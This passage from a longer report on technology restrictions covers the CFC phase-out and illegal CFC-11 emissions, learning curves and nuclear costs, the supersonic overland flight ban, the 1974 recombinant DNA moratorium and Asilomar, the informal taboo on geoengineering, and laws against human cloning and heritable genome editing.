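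In March 1988 an international scientific panel reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere. Within a week, DuPont's managers decided to stop making CFCs. One executive told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects that week. Maxwell and Briscoe are not persuaded, because the company had decided in 1986 that its future lay in substitutes. Writing on the company's behalf in *Du Pont's position on CFCs*, Glas urged all nations to speed up ratification, which would also suit a company with substitutes to sell.

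The restriction was less profitable than DuPont had hoped. Congress taxed the windfall from scarce CFCs and limited HCFCs, the substitutes DuPont had planned to use to meet up to 40% of future demand. Electronics firms, DuPont's most profitable remaining customers, switched to cleaning circuit boards with water-based solutions or stopped cleaning them.

### Did the substitutes come first?

The Montreal Protocol is a poor model for restricting a technology that has no substitutes if chemists already had good replacements for CFCs. In *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), his history of the negotiations, Edward Parson argues that the replacements appeared because governments had acted, which would make the protocol a more encouraging model.

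DuPont's chemists had identified several candidate substitutes for CFCs by the late 1970s, and European producers suspected in 1986 that the company had made a breakthrough. Once the industry conceded that it could develop substitutes within about five years, the EPA and environmental groups had a much stronger case for a complete ban. The Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* reported in 1988 that some replacements were already on sale, for food packaging and for cleaning electronics.

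The early CFC substitutes were toxic or expensive, and DuPont stopped paying for the research around 1980. Nobody would buy a chemical at five times the price while CFCs remained legal. After the treaty, companies that had never made CFCs joined in. The Scientist's *Can Chemists Save The World From Chemists?* describes a Florida company, Petroferm, whose researchers had worked mostly on petroleum and were now developing a new solvent. DuPont hadn't planned for the electronics firms' solution either. A manager at one of those firms said that the end of CFCs was clearly coming and that his company preferred to move at its own pace.

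The order also differed from one use to another. Aerosol makers had other propellants and switched before the law required it, whereas refrigerator makers had to wait for new chemicals and redesign their compressors. Overall, the laboratory work made the treaty easier to accept, and the treaty then led manufacturers to turn that work into products. A government considering a similar restriction needs some reason to think that engineers could develop an affordable substitute, even if none is available yet.

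### Trade limits and aid

A treaty among the main producers could still have failed if factories had moved to countries that didn't sign. The drafters tried to prevent this by limiting trade with non-members. Members could not import CFCs from non-members from 1990, or export CFCs to them from 1993. Members later stopped importing refrigerators, air conditioners and other products containing CFCs from non-members. They considered doing the same for goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards, but decided this was impractical. A country outside the treaty could avoid these limits by showing that it complied with the treaty anyway.

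The economist Scott Barrett gives these rules much of the credit in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003). Each new member made staying out more expensive, because outsiders had fewer countries left to trade with. South Korea, which exported refrigerators and cars, joined in 1992. The timing fits his argument, though South Korea may have had other reasons too. Members so rarely needed the trade limits that nobody knows how firmly they would have applied them.

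Poorer countries complained that industrialised countries, which used over 80% of the world's CFCs, now wanted everyone to pay for replacing them. The original treaty gave developing countries ten extra years, but China and India still didn't join. In 1990 the richer members set up a fund to cover the cost of conversion, with $240 million for the first three years if both countries signed. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. But the fund did not settle who would own the new technology. Large chemical companies had successfully resisted compulsory licensing, and Maxwell and Briscoe count small producers in developing countries as the main losers from the treaty.

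### The CFC-11 that nobody reported

By the start of 2010, countries were reporting that they had stopped producing CFCs. Old foam and cooling equipment would leak CFC-11 for decades, but the amount in the air should have fallen faster each year. Around 2013 the fall slowed instead. In 2018, Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) and his colleagues reported that somebody was probably making CFC-11 again.

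NOAA's *Factsheet for two papers that will appear in Nature* (2021) explains how scientists traced the CFC-11 emissions. Two networks measure the gas at 13 remote sites around the world. Researchers can calculate how much is being released from the yearly change in its concentration and the known rate at which it breaks down. They can't tell from remote sites which country it comes from, so Park, Prinn and Rigby (2021), in *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China*, used frequent measurements at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, where polluted air arrives from the mainland. They combined these with wind data to identify the likely source, mainly the Chinese provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

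The same air contained more carbon tetrachloride, the raw material for CFC-11, and more CFC-12, which factories usually make alongside it. Leaks from old refrigerators would not explain the extra carbon tetrachloride, so the emissions pointed to new production. In 2018, eighteen Chinese foam makers told investigators from the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, that they used CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternative.

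| Years | World emissions of CFC-11 (thousand tonnes a year) | Eastern China |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56 ± 10 | 7 ± 1.5 |
| 2014–2018 (eastern China: 2014–2017) | 70 ± 10 | 15 ± 4 |
| 2019 | 52 ± 10 | 5 ± 1 |

World emissions in 2019 were about a quarter below the average for 2014–2018. Inside Climate News' *A New Study Closes the Case on the Mysterious Rise* attributes the fall to a Chinese crackdown on illegal production, which came after the studies were published. Eastern China accounted for 60% of the fall, plus or minus 30 percentage points. Nobody has identified where the rest came from, because large parts of the world are too far from any monitoring station. NOAA cautions that emissions in 2019 may still have been 2,000 to 24,000 tonnes higher than they would have been without the illegal production. Some of the illegally produced gas is now inside insulation and will escape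 for years.

The restriction survived a serious violation, but the treaty's own reporting system, under which governments report their own production, did little to help detect it. The public announcement came about five years after the first excess emissions. The violators also weren't the kind of company that had negotiated with governments in the 1980s. DuPont could earn more from selling substitutes than from selling CFCs, while a small foam factory was only a buyer and saved money by choosing the cheaper gas.

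### The learning curve

CFC substitutes became viable because companies built factories and made the substitutes in quantity. A restriction has the opposite effect on the technology it covers, because engineers get less practice building it. The usual way to estimate this effect is with a learning curve. In 1936 the American aircraft engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by about a fifth each time a factory's total output doubled. Researchers have since found similar patterns for many products, including solar panels.

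If the first unit costs C₁, the Nth unit costs C₁ × N^(−b), where b measures how fast costs fall. Each doubling of N multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). If cost falls by 20% per doubling, 2^(−b) is 0.8 and b is about 0.32, so after d doublings the cost is 0.8^d × C₁.

The table is purely illustrative and describes no real technology. It assumes a 20% fall per doubling and a starting cost of 100.

| Doublings | Units built | Cost of the latest unit |
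|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 |
| 1 | 2 | 80 |
| 4 | 16 | 41 |
| 7 | 128 | 21 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 11 |

If a government halts the technology after four doublings, its cost stays at 41, nearly four times what it would have been after ten. If a permitted alternative costs 30, the restricted technology would have become cheaper at around the 42nd unit, but builders stopped at the 16th. If the government lifts the restriction, somebody must still pay more than the market price for about 26 units before the technology can compete. A restriction can therefore continue to have an effect after its repeal. Like opposition to geoengineering experiments, it also causes a loss that people don't see, because the cheap version is never built.

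The curve is a pattern in past data, and there are two good reasons to treat it with caution. First, costs may fall for other reasons, such as research or cheaper materials, and people then buy more because the price is lower, so rising output is partly an effect of falling costs. Second, a country that stops building may lose little if others continue and will sell what they learn.

### Why reactors became more expensive

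AI Impacts applies this argument to nuclear power. It says that each doubling of nuclear capacity cut the cost per kilowatt by a steady fraction until about 1970, when regulation and public opposition reduced construction and experimentation, and therefore learning. It cites Peter Lang's *Nuclear Power Learning and Deployment Rates* (2017), which covers seven countries with more than half of all the reactors ever built. Lang calculates that if the early trend had continued, nuclear power would now cost about a tenth of what it does.

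Some evidence suggests that reactors cost more to build when an industry has lost experience. In the United States, orders for new reactors stopped in the late 1970s. When a Georgia utility began building the two Vogtle reactors in the 2010s, it used a new design, and its suppliers and workers had little recent experience. The reactors took more than ten years to build and cost over 30 billion dollars, more than twice the original estimate. South Korea kept building similar reactors one after another, and Jessica Lovering and colleagues found in 2016 that its costs had fallen. But their Korean figures came from the industry, and critics pointed out that nobody had audited them independently.

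Lang's figure of a tenth is much less convincing. Manufacturers sold many of the first large American plants at fixed prices and lost money on them, so the early prices understated the true costs. Part of the early fall also came from moving from small demonstration plants to big ones, a gain that can't continue forever. More importantly, costs rose in France, which did not stop building. It built more than fifty reactors in about two decades, with firm state support. In 2010 Arnulf Grubler estimated that the later ones cost over three times as much per kilowatt as the first, in real terms. The French state auditor's 2012 figures showed a much smaller increase. Economists who used them found that costs fell when builders repeated a design but rose when they moved to a larger or more complicated one.

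In a 2020 study in *Joule*, Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues examined what American nuclear builders had spent the extra money on. More than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 was for things other than hardware, such as engineering services and supervising workers. Later plants of the same basic design cost more than the first one. Safety rules explained only part of the rising cost of containment buildings. This makes it hard to accept AI Impacts' claim that safety oversight multiplied American construction costs by ten. The two explanations overlap, though, because workers who wait for an inspector or rebuild a wall to meet a new rule also need supervising. High interest rates and slower growth in electricity demand also hurt the industry in those years.

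A country can lose the benefits of learning without any restriction if it changes designs too often, as France's rising nuclear costs show. A restriction makes this loss more likely because it interrupts the series of similar projects. This explains why lifting a nuclear ban rarely leads straight to construction, but it doesn't show that the bans made nuclear power expensive.

### Supersonic flight without the boom

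An aircraft flying faster than sound creates a shock wave that people on the ground hear as a sonic boom. In 1964 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tested how Americans would react by subjecting Oklahoma City to eight booms a day for six months. According to Popular Science's *Supersonic jets want a comeback. But can Americans stand the boom?*, the share of residents who said they could live with the booms fell from 91% to 73%, and the agency received more than 5,000 damage claims. The physicist William Shurcliff founded a league against the boom in 1967. Environmentalists joined the opposition, as did economists who doubted that the planned American supersonic airliner would ever make money. Congress stopped funding the airliner in 1971.

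In 1973 the FAA banned civil supersonic flight over land. By then American manufacturers had no supersonic airliner to protect, and the ban mainly hurt Concorde, which Britain and France had built. Concorde might not have sold well even without the ban, since Pan Am and TWA had given up their purchase options that January. It flew mostly over oceans until it retired in 2003.

The ban had no end date, but the reasons for it could stop applying. According to the FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), the agency said in 1973 that it objected to the sonic boom rather than the speed, that researchers couldn't name an acceptable level of boom, and that aircraft might one day fly at supersonic speed without a boom reaching the ground. It kept an exception for test flights, which Hermeus received as recently as April 2026. For most of the time since 1973, hardly anyone pushed for a change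 on these grounds. The FAA began working on noise standards for a new generation of supersonic aircraft in 1986 but dropped its proposal in 1994.

Boom Supersonic, a Colorado company, changed that. In early 2025 its small test aircraft XB-1 flew faster than sound without people on the ground hearing it. The technique, called Mach cutoff, works because sound travels faster in the warmer air lower down. At the right height and a modest supersonic speed, the shock wave bends back upwards before it reaches the ground. In June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban. The order set a deadline of 3 December 2025, according to the National Law Review's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), but the agency did not publish its proposal until 2 July 2026.

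The proposal would replace the speed limit with a limit of 0.11 pounds per square foot on the pressure of the boom at ground level. Concorde's boom was about 2 pounds per square foot, according to Popular Science, or about 18 times the proposed limit. Aerospace America points out that the FAA chose to measure pressure rather than how much a sound annoys people. Popular Science objects that the agency is acting before anyone has tested how communities respond to the new aircraft. The 1960s test that settled the matter lasted six months and covered a whole city, while the evidence for quiet flight comes from a few flights by an aircraft much smaller than an airliner.

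The public could comment on the proposed rule until 17 August 2026. The FAA also needs a separate rule on take-off and landing noise, and Free Times' *FAA Moves to Lift 53-Year-Old Ban on Supersonic Flights Over Land* (2026) reports that the agency wants to finish both rules by mid-2027. In March 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would require the FAA to allow supersonic flights whose boom never reaches the ground. DLA Piper's *Proposed FAA rule would allow civil supersonic flight* (2026) reported that the bill was awaiting action in the Senate that July. The ban remains in force because the FAA had not issued a final rule as of late 2026.

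It isn't clear how much revenue the ban prevents. Boom has 130 orders and pre-orders for its planned airliner, Overture, but Rolls-Royce left the project in 2022 and three other engine makers declined to join. Scott Kirby, who runs United Airlines, a Boom customer, said in October 2026 that Overture would miss its 2029 target (EconoTimes, *United CEO Says Boom Supersonic's Overture Will Miss Its 2029 Target*, 2026). The FAA estimates savings of only about 2.4 million dollars from the rule, all from less paperwork for test flights. This weak financial incentive was still enough to put a 53-year-old ban at risk, because no industry profits from keeping it. The people who benefit from the ban live under possible flight paths, and most of them have never heard a sonic boom.

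### Who defends a restriction, and when the temptation returns

Firms reliably defend a restriction when it creates a market for something they sell. After DuPont's replacements for CFCs turned out to warm the climate, governments agreed in Kigali in 2016 to cut the use of those too. Chemours, which had taken over DuPont's refrigerant business, supported the cuts, as did its competitor Honeywell. Both had newer, more expensive products ready. They supported the cuts for the sake of those products, and a company in that position will also lobby against any rule that restricts its new product, as DuPont did over HCFCs.

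A restriction doesn't always have allies in the industry it affects. Maxwell and Briscoe thought the ozone treaty was a poor guide to climate policy, because a handful of companies stood to gain from replacing CFCs and the costs were spread thinly over their customers. Cutting carbon emissions would impose concentrated costs on powerful industries. If a restricted product earns its makers a lot of money and they have no substitute to sell, voters, officials or other industries will have to defend the restriction.

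Companies can be tempted to return to a restricted technology even when the technology hasn't changed. Some Chinese foam makers went back to a chemical from the 1930s because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. The temptation can also return when engineers remove the harm that justified the restriction, or seem to. Where high costs keep a technology from being used, somebody has to pay for the first expensive units, as Sweden's parliament has offered to do for reactors.

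Boom has tried to get the practice it needs in a different market. The core of its engine, which first ran in November 2026, is also meant to drive gas turbines that supply electricity to data centres. New Atlas' *Concorde's heir fires up its engine core* (2026) reports that the two machines share over 75% of their parts. If the turbines sell, Boom will learn to build much of a supersonic engine cheaply without selling any airliners, and the ban on supersonic flight over land can't prevent that. But the first customer's order, for 29 turbines at 1.25 billion dollars in total, collapsed in September.

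## Moratoria that scientists impose on themselves

In 1974, before anyone was selling products made with recombinant DNA, a group of biologists asked their colleagues to stop some experiments with it. The group had no legal authority and could not punish anyone who refused. Scientists still complied for seven months, until they agreed on safety rules instead. Climate scientists never formally agreed to restrict solar geoengineering, the proposal to cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight, but they kept up an informal restriction on it for much longer.

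### The letter of July 1974

In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student of the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg, told a summer course that she planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes how her instructor, Robert Pollack, contacted Berg and insisted that she stop. Berg saw no real danger at first, but this one colleague's objection was enough for Mertz to give up the project, and Berg came to agree that they should wait.

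By the end of 1973 other researchers had made *E. coli* copy genes from a different bacterium and from a frog, with a method that many laboratories could use. The US National Academy of Sciences asked Berg to form a committee. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment:

- giving bacteria genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance that such bacteria didn't already have
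- joining DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria

They also advised colleagues to think carefully before putting other animal DNA into bacteria, but didn't ask them to stop. They admitted that their concern rested on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk".

The request was harder to dismiss because the signatories included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed the method and had a great deal to gain from using it freely. Some Europeans were suspicious anyway. Charles Weissmann, a molecular biologist in Zurich, recalled hearing that the Americans were creating a "closed shop", in which they would exploit their early results while everyone else waited.

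According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, the moratorium was "universally observed". That may be true of scientists who published their work, but the Soviet Union was then starting a secret programme to engineer germs for weapons, and its scientists had no reason to fear the disapproval of American colleagues. The moratorium was also fairly easy to keep, because it did not cover most recombinant DNA work and the signatories had promised a conference within months to reconsider it.

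### Asilomar and the grading of risk

About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. They decided that most of the work should go ahead, with precautions matched to each experiment's estimated risk. The table gives the four levels of precaution from *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975). Each level adds to the precautions of the one above it in the table.

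| Risk | Main precautions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Lab coats; no eating, drinking or smoking | Joining DNA from bacteria that swap genes in nature |
| Low | No pipetting by mouth; restricted access; cabinets for work that makes a spray | Joining DNA from bacteria that don't normally swap genes |
| Moderate | Gloves; air pressure kept low so that air flows inwards; weakened bacteria | Putting DNA from animal viruses or mammals into bacteria |
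| High | Airlocks; showers on leaving; filtered or burned exhaust air; rigorously tested weakened bacteria | Some work with genes that make a germ more dangerous |

The participants ruled out a few experiments for the time being: cloning DNA from highly dangerous germs, cloning genes for toxins, and growing more than ten litres of a culture that could make something harmful.

The most original idea at the meeting was to use weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory, so that an escape would matter much less. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines that named the four building levels P1 to P4 and graded the bacteria from EK1 to EK3. At EK2, on average only one bacterium in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory. At EK3, researchers also had to confirm this by feeding the bacteria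 to animals.

Donald Fredrickson, who ran the NIH, writes that by then the voluntary agreements, including the one made at Asilomar, "were losing their hold on the scientists" (Fredrickson, in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*). The NIH could enforce its guidelines because it funded the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects and could withdraw its money. Other federal agencies adopted the same rules for the research they funded. The guidelines did not bind private companies, but most chose to follow them.

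Inspecting every laboratory bench was difficult. In The Harvard Crimson's *Should Recombinant DNA Work End* (1976), a Harvard biologist pointed out that every level of containment required insect control, but the biologist's own fifty-year-old building was full of red ants that nobody could get rid of.

### What loosened the rules

Within six months, Fredrickson thought the guidelines clearly needed revising. Molecular biologists had written them with too little advice from experts on infection, who knew how unlikely it was that K-12, the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli*, could cause an epidemic. A workshop at Falmouth, Massachusetts, reviewed the evidence on such strains in June 1977. In January 1978, American and European virologists met at Ascot, England, and concluded that cloning a virus's DNA was no riskier than handling the virus itself and usually safer.

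Much of this was expert reasoning from what biologists already knew, and a direct test took longer. The European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO), an association of leading scientists, had researchers attach DNA from polyoma, a mouse virus, to bacterial DNA and measure how well it infected mouse cells. None of the combinations was as infectious as the virus's own DNA. But EMBO's committee was still waiting for the final results when the NIH relaxed its rules in December 1978.

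Rivalry between countries also put pressure on the restrictions. In 1974, Europeans worried that a moratorium would protect the American lead. By 1977, Americans were hearing that caution might lose them that lead. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) describes an experiment with virus DNA that French authorities approved for a P3 laboratory, when the American rules required the stricter P4. In December 1977, EMBO's John Tooze told an NIH hearing that the American rules were too strict, and *The New York Times* reported that Europeans were already doing studies that Americans could not.

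The revised guidelines exempted many experiments and put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted special precautions. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) lists the later steps. In January 1980 the NIH lowered the requirements for many experiments with K-12, which about 80% of studies used, and in July 1981 it exempted research with K-12 from the guidelines. That year David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, and a colleague proposed turning the remaining rules into a voluntary code. In February 1982 the NIH's advisory committee voted 17 to 3 to keep them compulsory for institutions that took NIH money.

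Congress could have taken the decision away from scientists. In 1977 and 1978 its members introduced a dozen bills, ranging from licences for laboratories to a complete halt until somebody had assessed the risks. Scientific organisations lobbied hard against them, and none reached a vote in either chamber. The threat gave researchers a reason to follow the guidelines, since a scandal would have strengthened the case for a law. It also made the guidelines harder to loosen. Fredrickson, who was defending his own agency, complains that they stayed practically frozen for two and a half years while his staff held hearings, fought lawsuits and wrote an environmental impact statement. The dates support his account.

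### Patents and the race for insulin

In November 1974, four months after Cohen and Boyer signed the letter, Stanford applied for a patent on their method. Berg feared that publicity about the application would derail the discussion of safety, and few of the scientists at Asilomar seem to have known about it. When critics challenged Cohen in 1976, he answered that Stanford would require companies licensing the method to follow the NIH guidelines.

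Boyer co-founded Genentech in April 1976 to make medicines from engineered bacteria, starting with human hormones. Several groups were soon competing to clone the insulin gene. In early 1977 a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), apparently by mistake, used a piece of carrier DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. Yi reports that the laboratory learned of the breach on 4 February but kept studying the results for another month before destroying them. The breach came to light because rumours reached the university's administrators. A journalist who had spent three months in Boyer's laboratory wrote that it seemed "almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

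Genentech found a legal way around the strictest rules, which applied to natural human DNA because it might carry unknown viruses. The company's partners built an insulin gene from chemicals instead, and in September 1978 Genentech announced that its bacteria had made human insulin. A rival group from Harvard had to take its work to a P4 laboratory in Britain.

Yi lists commercial ambition as one cause of the relaxation. It gave researchers a motive to follow the guidelines less carefully, but there is less evidence that companies got them changed. The guidelines didn't bind companies, and the people who pressed hardest for the 1978 revision were academic biologists who wanted to do their experiments. Going into business could still damage a scientist's reputation. Cohen declined to join Genentech, partly because he was lobbying against legislation and did not want to lose credibility.

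### Who was missing at Asilomar

The organisers briefly considered inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who had written about the social consequences of genetic engineering, but did not invite him after he proposed discussing eugenics and who should control research. David Baltimore opened the conference by excluding two subjects, the genetic engineering of humans and military uses. Critics have complained ever since that the people who wanted to do the experiments defined the problem as one of laboratory safety, which they were best qualified to solve. At least one participant conceded part of this, recalling that some basic questions were dealt with "in great disorder, or not confronted at all" (quoted in Fredrickson, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, 1991).

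Berg replied that the meeting had only a few days to answer an urgent practical question, while the engineering of humans was still remote. The National Library of Medicine adds that the scientists' caution did much to calm the public. The process later became more open. Fredrickson insisted on a public hearing in February 1976, which annoyed many scientists, and at the end of 1978 the NIH's advisory committee gained six members who weren't biologists.

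Some scientists feared that outsiders would stop the research. They had some reason to, because in July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard and MIT, suspended the riskier experiments. But the council then handed the question to a panel of residents, who heard about a hundred hours of evidence and recommended letting the work proceed under slightly stricter rules than the NIH's. Ordinary people could evidently judge the safety question sensibly, but the council had not asked them about ethics. Later scientists and legislators took up the question of altering human embryos.

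### The taboo on cooling the planet

Climate scientists restricted work on geoengineering informally, without a letter or a list of forbidden experiments. A large volcanic eruption cools the world for a year or two by putting sulphur into the stratosphere, and researchers had suggested since the 1970s that aircraft could do the same. Most climate scientists avoided the subject because they worried that talk of a cheap remedy would weaken efforts to cut emissions, and a researcher who took it up risked looking irresponsible. AI Impacts estimates that using aircraft this way would cost 1 to 10 billion dollars a year, which many governments could afford.

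In August 2006 Paul Crutzen published an article in the journal *Climatic Change* calling for research on adding sulphur to the stratosphere. He had shared a Nobel Prize for explaining how the ozone layer breaks down, which made him hard to dismiss as a crank or a friend of the oil industry. He wrote that cutting emissions would be far better but that hopes of it looked like "a pious wish". Ralph Cicerone, president of the US National Academy of Sciences, wrote in an accompanying comment that some people had opposed publication even after the article passed peer review, for reasons that weren't wholly scientific. Journals can enforce a taboo by rejecting articles that break it, but the editor of *Climatic Change* published this one.

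AI Impacts reports that the number of papers on geoengineering was more than 20 times higher two years after Crutzen took up the subject. There were very few papers to begin with, so the new field was smaller than the ratio suggests. Other scientists were also losing faith in emission cuts, and some would probably have taken up the subject without him. Still, the timing suggests that many had been waiting for someone with a secure reputation to go first.

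### Two balloons

Crutzen made it respectable to study geoengineering on a computer, but even tiny outdoor experiments remained very hard to carry out. In 2011 a British project called SPICE planned to spray water from a hose held up by a balloon a kilometre high. After bad publicity the organisers postponed the test, and more than fifty campaign groups signed a letter against it. The scientists cancelled it in 2012. Their leader blamed a conflict of interest, because people connected with the project had applied for a patent on a similar balloon.

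Harvard's SCoPEx experiment would have released a kilogram or two of mineral dust in the stratosphere and measured how it spread. The team planned a balloon flight over northern Sweden in 2021 to test the equipment without releasing any dust. That February the Saami Council, which represents the region's indigenous people, and Swedish environmental groups demanded that the team cancel the flight. About a month later Harvard's own advisory committee recommended a delay for public consultation. The balloon never flew, and Harvard ended the project in March 2024.

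Harrison estimates that public pressure raised the probability of cancellation by 30 to 60 percentage points for SCoPEx and by 10 to 30 for SPICE. Like his figure for GM crops, these are personal judgements, but the difference between them is reasonable because the SPICE scientists had another reason to stop, while the Harvard committee acted within weeks of the letter. Critics could also embarrass a university instead of having to persuade a government, and Harrison notes that universities are more sensitive to public pressure than large companies are.

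Scientists remain divided over solar geoengineering. In January 2022 a group of scholars asked governments to promise never to deploy it, to stop funding its development and to ban outdoor experiments. Hundreds of academics have signed their appeal. Other researchers, among them the climate scientist James Hansen, published a letter in 2023 supporting more research, including small field experiments.

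### People with nothing to lose

Colleagues can restrain a scientist who needs grants, publications and a good reputation, but they have little influence over anyone else. In 2022 Make Sunsets, an American company with 750,000 dollars from investors, launched balloons in Mexico carrying less than ten grams of sulphur each, and it sells "cooling credits" to customers. An independent researcher in Britain secretly launched balloons in 2021 and 2022, using equipment that cost less than a thousand dollars. Neither could have affected the climate, since an airliner, by Harrison's figures, emits about 100 grams of sulphur a minute. But the launches showed that anyone could ignore the norm cheaply, and Mexico's government announced a ban in response in January 2023.

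Stardust, an American-Israeli company, is a more serious challenge. In October 2025 it announced that it had raised 60 million dollars to develop its own reflective particle. It says it would use the particle only if governments hired it to. Many academic researchers, including some who support experiments, dislike the idea of a company owning such a technology, but Stardust's funding doesn't depend on their approval.

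Some governments have funded geoengineering research, while others have banned geoengineering. In May 2025 Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency announced almost £57 million for research on cooling the climate, including a few small outdoor experiments. One of the projects, led by a Cambridge engineer who had worked on SPICE, would expose mineral dust to the stratosphere and bring it back without releasing any. In the United States, Tennessee banned geoengineering in 2024, and Florida and Louisiana followed in 2025. Florida made it a crime punishable by prison. Many supporters of these laws believe that aircraft are already spraying chemicals in secret, a theory that climate scientists reject.

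So the restriction no longer depends mainly on scientists. An article by a respected researcher could break the old taboo, but changing Florida's law would take a majority in the legislature. New safety data may not do much to change the law either, if voters support a ban because they believe in a secret spraying programme.

### Proving safety without experiments

Opponents of geoengineering experiments can cite a lack of safety evidence that they helped to cause. The biologists of 1974 largely avoided this problem. They asked the NIH in the same letter to start testing the hazards, and they left enough research unrestricted for experience to accumulate. They could also test what they feared on a few mice in a sealed room. An opponent still sued in 1977 to block the NIH's main risk experiment, which was similar to EMBO's, but the court refused in March 1978. If he had won, biologists would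 have had less evidence that the research was safe, and he could have cited that lack as a reason to continue the restrictions.

Geoengineering is harder to test. SCoPEx might have shown how particles clump together and react with ozone, and the objections to it left those questions less well answered. But no experiment with two kilograms of dust could show how releasing millions of tonnes a year would affect the Asian monsoon. Researchers have to estimate that from computer models and past eruptions, and the only full test would be to release that much for years. Opponents can therefore reasonably answer the charge of circularity by arguing that small experiments would make the technology more usable without settling whether it was safe.

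Some of the objections to geoengineering are about governance rather than physical safety. The scholars who want governments to renounce it argue that no existing institution could control it fairly, since one country's preferred temperature might bring drought to another. The Asilomar scientists could loosen their rules as they learned more about a bacterium, but a balloon experiment can't settle who should control the global temperature.

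## Limits on cloning and on inheritable changes to human embryos

The biologists at Asilomar left the genetic engineering of humans off their agenda. Governments began to ban it in the 1990s, when it was still a remote prospect.

In reproductive cloning, scientists would take the nucleus of one of a person's body cells, put it into an egg whose own nucleus they had removed, prompt the egg to divide, and transfer the embryo to a womb. The child would be the person's genetic twin, born years later. Scientists use the same technique to make cloned embryos for research, but they don't transfer those embryos to a womb.

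Heritable genome editing means changing the genes of an embryo, egg or sperm so that the change passes to later generations. Ordinary gene therapy alters only the patient's cells, and regulators have approved it for diseases such as sickle cell. Heritable editing became practical only after 2012, when the biochemists Emmanuelle Charpentier and Jennifer Doudna and their colleagues described CRISPR-Cas9, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen point. Some countries let researchers edit an embryo, study it and then destroy it, but do not let them use it to start a pregnancy.

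### Laws against something nobody could do

Germany outlawed both human cloning and heritable genetic changes in 1990. Most governments acted on cloning only after the news in 1997 that scientists had cloned Dolly the sheep. Within two weeks, President Clinton barred federal money for cloning humans. The Council of Europe, a human-rights body with many more members than the EU, opened a protocol against cloning for signature in January 1998. Japan passed a law in 2000 with prison sentences of up to ten years. The British government thought its 1990 embryo law already covered cloning, but a court ruled in November 2001 that it didn't, because the law defined an embryo as the product of fertilisation. Parliament passed a separate ban within three weeks.

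The US Congress never passed a ban on human cloning, though hardly anyone on either side of the debate wanted cloned babies. The House of Representatives voted for a ban in 2001 and again in 2003, but its bills would also have outlawed cloning embryos for stem-cell research, and the Senate would not accept that. Because of the same dispute, the United Nations adopted only a non-binding declaration in 2005.

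The main treaty on heritable changes is the Council of Europe's 1997 Oviedo Convention. Hildt (2016), in *Human Germline Interventions*, quotes its Article 13, which allows changes to the human genome only for prevention, diagnosis or treatment, and only if the aim is not to change the genes of any descendants. The article makes no exception for changes that prove safe, so better technology would not lift the restriction. About thirty states have ratified the convention. Britain has never signed because it found the text too strict, and Germany because it found it too lax.

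The American restriction works through the budget. A company can normally begin testing a new treatment on people 30 days after it applies to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), unless the agency objects. Since December 2015, Congress has put a clause into the FDA's annual funding law that treats any application involving a heritably modified embryo as never received. The 30 days therefore never start, and the FDA can't assess the evidence. The clause would lapse if Congress left it out one year, but it has lasted because it is part of a law that legislators need to pass for other reasons, and few of them want to be known for removing it. A House subcommittee dropped it in 2019, and the full committee restored it within weeks.

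Professional guidelines also address inheritable changes to human embryos. Brokowski (2018), in *Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?*, examined 61 ethics statements on the subject that organisations had issued in about three years. Such statements have no legal force, like the old taboo on geoengineering.

Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues (2020), in *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*, surveyed 106 countries and found relevant policy documents in 96. The table shows how those 96 treat pregnancies and laboratory research, using counts from the Center for Genetics and Society's *Assessing the Global Policy Landscape for Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* and *New research shows that heritable genome editing is prohibited in most countries*.

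| Policy | Pregnancy with an edited embryo | Laboratory research only |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted | 0 | 11 |
| Prohibited | 70 | 19 |
| Prohibited, with possible exceptions | 5 | 4 |
| No policy, or unclear | 21 | 62 |

Two of the four researchers worked at the Center for Genetics and Society, which campaigns against heritable editing, but the team published the legal texts country by country, so others can check the counts. It is still easy to read too much into those counts. Darnovsky, Hasson and Krahn (2021) explain in *Response to Levrier re*, a reply to a critic, that they classified what the documents permit and did not examine how courts might apply them. Under this method, a guideline without penalties could count as a prohibition.

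There seems to be no later survey on the same scale. *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* (Hunt, 2026) still refers to the law in 70 countries, which matches the 2020 figure for outright bans. In 2024, South Africa's research-ethics guidelines set out conditions for heritable editing, even though a statute appears to forbid it.

### He Jiankui's experiment

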